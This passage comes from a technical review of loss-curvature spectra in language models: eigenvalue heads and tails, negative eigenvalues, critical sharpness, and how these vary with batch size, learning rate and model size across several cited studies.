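Meterez and colleagues trained their model with Adam on web text, using batches of 1, 64 or 1,024 sequences. They measured the spectrum after 10%, 50% and 100% of training, on 10 million tokens each time. Measuring on 100 million tokens instead made no significant difference, and the method recovered artificial spectra with known eigenvalues.

With batches of 1 and 64, the spectrum split into a head and a tail at around rank 8,192, the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary. The eigenvectors in the head lay mostly in the unembedding layer, which turns the model's internal features into a score for each token. A language model is a classifier with one class per token, so this looks like the same pattern found in image classifiers, which have about one outlier eigenvalue per class.

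If the vocabulary sets the number of eigenvalues in the head, a larger model with the same vocabulary should have about as many, as similarity by rank requires. But Meterez and colleagues tested only one vocabulary and one model size. The split also disappeared with batches of 1,024. They attribute this to Adam, which can remove the large eigenvalues by rescaling when the gradient contains little noise.

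The number of visible outliers also depends on how much text is used for the measurement. Granziol found none when feeding random tokens to a trained model with 1.5 billion parameters. With real news text, outliers appeared, and their number grew with the sample size. This may be partly because a small sample contains few of the rarer tokens. Sampling noise can also hide outliers in the bulk.

### The tail and the remaining loss

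Meterez and colleagues could resolve the tail of the spectrum from about rank 100,000 to rank 10 million. To compare slopes, they shifted the curves to meet at rank one million. The slopes agreed across batch sizes, with and without Adam's rescaling, most clearly for the Gauss-Newton matrix. The power-law exponent was about 0.96 for the Gauss-Newton matrix and 0.65 for the Hessian. The Hessian's tail is harder to resolve because the Lanczos method finds the extreme eigenvalues at both ends of the spectrum first.

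Meterez and colleagues call this tail universal across training settings, not across model sizes. Shifting the curves removes any difference in height, so the result shows only that they have similar shapes. Rank 10 million is also only 6% of the way through the spectrum.

Tang and colleagues found that the spectra of their language models also follow power laws. The power-law structure predicted how well a model generalized during training, while sharpness-based measures were nearly useless for this. Granziol and Juarev note that this evidence covers only models with fewer than a billion parameters. The exponents that Xie and colleagues measured in image classifiers were also close to 1, but they came from the top 1,000 eigenvalues or fewer, so their match with the exponent of 0.96 in the tail of a language model's spectrum could be a coincidence.

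Meterez and colleagues also estimated how much of the excess loss lay along each eigenvector. For a quadratic loss, a direction with eigenvalue λ and gradient component g accounts for g²/(2λ) of the excess. For the Gauss-Newton matrix with Adam's rescaling, this amount fell slowly with rank i, roughly as i^(−0.1) to i^(−0.2). If it fell as i^(−0.15) from the first rank to the ten-millionth, the first 100,000 directions would account for about 2% of the excess loss in that range.

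Kaplan and colleagues' inference from learning curves assumes that the loss is nearly quadratic late in training, and Meterez and colleagues found some support for this. Starting from the checkpoints at 80% and 90% of training, a quadratic model predicted the fall in loss to within 10% for the next 5% to 10% of the token budget. Starting from the checkpoints at 10% and 20%, it was that accurate for at most 0.3% of the budget. Their quadratic model uses the Gauss-Newton matrix, so it leaves out negative curvature. The approximation worked well when the learning rate decayed, but poorly when it stayed constant.

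The shape of the learning curve is a bigger problem for the inference. Across nearly all the tuned runs, the excess loss fell roughly in inverse proportion to training time. Theory predicts this rate when most of the excess comes from gradient noise rather than slow progress along flat directions. In that case, one cannot infer the spectrum's exponent from the learning curve's exponent.

### Why language models stop far from a minimum

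The networks in the 2017 size comparison had more parameters than training images and were trained on the same images repeatedly until the loss stopped falling. Language models usually train on each piece of text once, with many more tokens than parameters. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard compute-efficient ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, was trained on 4 trillion tokens, or about 570 per parameter. With so many examples, the bound on the rank of the Gauss-Newton matrix no longer guarantees any zero eigenvalues.

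The loss also has a minimum above zero, because the preceding text does not determine the next token. Finzi and colleagues give about 2 nats per token as a typical training loss, which is what a model would have if it gave every correct token a probability of 14%. For a two-class prediction, the factor p(1 − p) in the curvature is 0.12 at that probability and 0.0099 at 99%. Growing confidence therefore cannot flatten a language model's loss the way it flattens the loss of an image classifier that fits nearly every label. The calculation that gave the 2017 networks similar top eigenvalues of about 1/(ηt) does not apply to language models either, because it assumed such confidence.

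The remainder of the Hessian can be small even when the loss is large. It weights the curvature of each token's logit by the token's predicted probability, minus 1 if that token occurs. Suppose two tokens follow a certain context 60% and 40% of the time, and the model predicts these probabilities. The loss is then 0.67 nats, but the weights average to zero. Over enough text, the remainder therefore vanishes if the predicted probabilities are right, however uncertain the text is.

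This may be why the ordinary Hessian and Gauss-Newton matrix agreed in the head of the spectrum at every batch size that Meterez and colleagues tried. They agreed best in the tail with batches of 1,024. (In both matrices, Meterez and colleagues included fixed multipliers that scale the learning rates of different layers, so even their "raw" Hessian differs somewhat from the one Sagun and colleagues measured.)

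Some training methods leave a model in a region where the loss curves down about as much as up. In *WinQ*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained LLaMA-3-1B with weights rounded to between one and four bits, while the optimizer adjusted an unrounded copy. Positive and negative eigenvalues had comparable shares of the spectrum, so Li and colleagues describe the weights as stuck near saddle points. However, the gradient had not vanished and was still 0.1% to 1% as long as the weight vector.

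In the same experiments, the largest eigenvalues had magnitudes of about 6 with three-bit weights, 2 with two-bit weights and less than 1 with one-bit weights. When Li and colleagues moved the unrounded copy of a two-bit model's weights 40% of the way towards the rounded values, the largest eigenvalue magnitude rose by 84%, although such moves changed the loss by at most 3%. Comparing two model sizes therefore also requires storing and training their weights in the same way.

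### Large negative eigenvalues

The negative eigenvalues of the 2017 networks were tiny, but Granziol found very large ones in the 70-billion-parameter model. On Wikipedia articles, the most negative eigenvalue was nearly four times as large in magnitude as the largest positive one. Taken at face value, this means moving the parameters in some directions would lower the loss steeply, which is surprising in a trained model.

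Granziol and Juarev also found very large negative eigenvalues in gpt-oss-120b. They suggest that the model had not memorized the test text, so its loss on that text could still fall steeply. But they call the plot only indicative, because they did not know the model's training data and did not have the resources to repeat the measurement on samples of different sizes.

The choice of text probably explains part of the pattern. Granziol tested Pythia-12B, whose training data, a text collection called the Pile, is public. On the Pile, the negative eigenvalues disappeared when the sample was larger. On Wikipedia text, a larger sample made all the eigenvalues smaller, but large negative ones remained. Granziol describes this as text on which the model had not trained. (The Pile does contain Wikipedia articles, so differences in formatting may matter as well.)

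This pattern fits the argument about predicted probabilities. If a model's probabilities are less accurate on unfamiliar text, the remainder, which produces the negative eigenvalues, is larger there. The two largest models were also trained further after learning to predict ordinary text, so Granziol and Juarev measured a different loss from the one these models were last trained to reduce.

The estimate for gpt-oss-120b has two more weaknesses. It used sequences of 64 tokens, whereas the Pythia measurements used up to 2,048. It also relied on very small parameter changes. Granziol and Juarev computed finite differences by moving the parameters a distance of 10⁻⁴ in each direction, which changes a typical parameter by only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ when spread over 120 billion parameters. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers near 0.02 are about 2 × 10⁻⁹ apart, so a weight of that size would usually not change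 at all.

With Pythia-160M, a distance of 10⁻⁵ was already too short, and the estimated spectrum looked like that of a random matrix. That distance changed a typical parameter by about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰, more than twice the change in the larger model. Extreme eigenvalues may still be detectable despite the rounding if their eigenvectors are concentrated in relatively few parameters, because those parameters then move further. Granziol and Juarev saw no obvious signs of rounding errors in the 120-billion-parameter spectrum, but they tested only one distance on that model.

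Adam's rescaling can also produce large negative eigenvalues, even on a model's own training data. In the model Meterez and colleagues studied, the negative eigenvalues of the preconditioned Hessian were as large in magnitude as the positive ones with batches of 64, and much larger with batches of 1,024. The eigenvectors for these negative eigenvalues lay almost entirely in the input weights of the feed-forward layers. Meterez and colleagues suspect that the cause is units that are almost never active. The gradients of such a unit are nearly always zero, so Adam divides by a very small number, which magnifies any curvature in that unit's weights.

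### Does sharpness rise or fall?

Tracking sharpness through the training of a large model would take many Hessian-vector products. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, use a substitute that requires only the loss. They take the optimizer's next update and find the critical learning rate η_c, the smallest at which the update would increase the loss. The critical sharpness is 2/η_c. They double or halve the learning rate until they have bracketed η_c, then narrow the bracket. The whole search takes five or six evaluations of the loss.

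On a quadratic loss with plain gradient descent, the critical sharpness is

Σcᵢ²λᵢ / Σcᵢ²,

where cᵢ is the component of the gradient along the i-th eigenvector. It is an average of the eigenvalues, weighted by the gradient, so it cannot exceed the sharpness. In the loss with curvatures 20 and 1, a gradient of (2, 1) gives a critical sharpness of 16.2, while a gradient of (0.1, 1) gives about 1.2. Two models with identical spectra can therefore have very different critical sharpness. With Adam, the same formula holds approximately for the preconditioned Hessian and a rescaled gradient.

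Kalra and colleagues checked critical sharpness on small transformers, where it followed the top eigenvalue of the preconditioned Hessian throughout training. It tracked sharpness less closely in an image network trained on full batches, where sharpness rose gradually but critical sharpness stayed nearly constant before jumping to the stability threshold.

Across the public checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, critical sharpness fell rapidly at the beginning and then rose for the rest of the first stage, the main training run. It kept rising during a second stage of training on 50 billion tokens of selected text. The learning rate fell through most of the first stage and all of the second, which raised the stability threshold and allowed the curvature to grow.

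In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite. They trained models with 93 million and 170 million parameters, using the LLaMA-2 architecture, and computed the top eigenvalues of the ordinary Hessian. Sharpness was very low at random initialization, jumped after the first update and then fell steeply. They contrast this early flattening with the progressive sharpening that Cohen and colleagues saw in image networks.

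The two results conflict less than they seem to, because both groups found an early fall and Zhou and colleagues did not measure the top eigenvalues under a decaying learning rate. They raised the rate over 16 steps and then held it constant. In the small transformers of Kalra and colleagues, the preconditioned sharpness likewise fell while the learning rate was rising, stayed level while the rate was constant, and rose only when the rate decayed.

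The two groups also measured different matrices, so a model can become flatter by one measure and sharper by the other. For example, if the ordinary curvature along some parameter falls from 200 to 100 while Adam's divisor for that parameter falls from 1 to 0.1, the preconditioned curvature rises from 200 to 1,000.

For the later part of training, Zhou and colleagues plotted the loss along a random direction instead of computing eigenvalues. Near the current point, the average rise in this plot is proportional to the sum of the eigenvalues, so the plot does not measure sharpness. At the end of training, smaller batches gave wider curves. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to gradient noise, whose strength in their theory depends on the learning rate divided by the batch size.

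Neither study shows what the ordinary sharpness does late in training as the learning rate decays. Meterez and colleagues provide some evidence. Their ordinary and preconditioned spectra both changed little in the second half of training, while the learning rate fell to about a sixth of its value. However, they saw signs that curvature began to grow again as the rate fell, and a moderate rise in the top eigenvalue would be easy to miss on plots that cover six orders of magnitude.

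They also tested how close training was to instability by restarting it from checkpoints on a quadratic approximation of the loss, with different learning rates and batch sizes. Most checkpoints were within a factor of two of the point where training would diverge. With batches of 1,024, the learning rate set this limit, as it does at the ordinary edge of stability, while with smaller batches gradient noise also mattered. If larger models use lower learning rates or larger batches, their top eigenvalues may differ for that reason alone.

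The text used for the measurement can matter as much as the model. Kalra and colleagues computed updates for OLMo-2 7B from one mixture of texts, then measured how far the model could move before its loss on another text increased. When the updates came mostly from mathematical text, the critical sharpness was about ten times as high for ordinary pretraining text as for the other test tasks. Measuring every model on the same text, such as Wikipedia articles, therefore does not make the comparison equal if the models were trained on different data.

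### Two sizes from one family

Granziol and Juarev measured two sizes of Pythia, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, on text from their common training data. They concluded that larger models trained on the same data have more stable global curvature, meaning that the estimated spectrum changes less with the distance used in the finite-difference method. The smaller model's spectrum showed clear outliers for distances between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, with modest differences near the upper end. The larger model's spectrum was relatively consistent over the same range.

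This does not mean that the two spectra are equal, since the larger model's eigenvalues could all be ten times as large and still change little with the distance. Granziol and Juarev do not compare the two models' eigenvalues rank by rank. They also conclude that the spectra are steady across sample sizes, but the sample-size test they describe used the smaller model, where 30 times as much text made no meaningful difference.

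Even the test of steadiness did not compare the two models on quite equal terms. The larger model has nine times as many parameters, so moving it a given distance in parameter space changes each parameter only about a third as much. Both models trained on the same amount of text, so the smaller one saw nine times as many tokens per parameter.

Zhou and colleagues came closer to equal conditions, because their two models shared an architecture, dataset, batch size and learning rate. The top eigenvalues of both models jumped and then fell early in training. However, the larger model had only 1.8 times as many parameters, and the measurements cover the beginning of training rather than the end.

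Finzi and colleagues used Pythia checkpoints from a much wider range of models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, each taken when the model had seen about 20 tokens per parameter. They were studying why larger models generalize better, and one factor was that larger models lost less accuracy when their weights were rounded to a few bits. This gives an indirect clue about curvature, because if rounding adds independent errors of variance s² to every weight, the loss rises on average by about ½s² times the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues.

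Under similarity by fraction, that sum would grow about 170-fold from the smallest Pythia model to the largest, so rounding would do more damage to larger models unless the errors became much smaller. The evidence from rounding is weak, because many rounding methods produce errors that avoid steep directions, and rounding to a few bits may move the weights too far for a quadratic approximation to hold. But it agrees with the trace measurements of Noci and colleagues and the gradient-noise measurements of Qiu and colleagues.

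The method of Meterez and colleagues could provide a direct test on models of moderate size, such as Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. These two models share a vocabulary and training data, so one could check whether the head of the spectrum ends at the same rank in both and whether the eigenvalues in it are the same size. Storing 1,200 Lanczos vectors would take about 0.8 terabytes for Pythia-160M and 2 terabytes for Pythia-410M.
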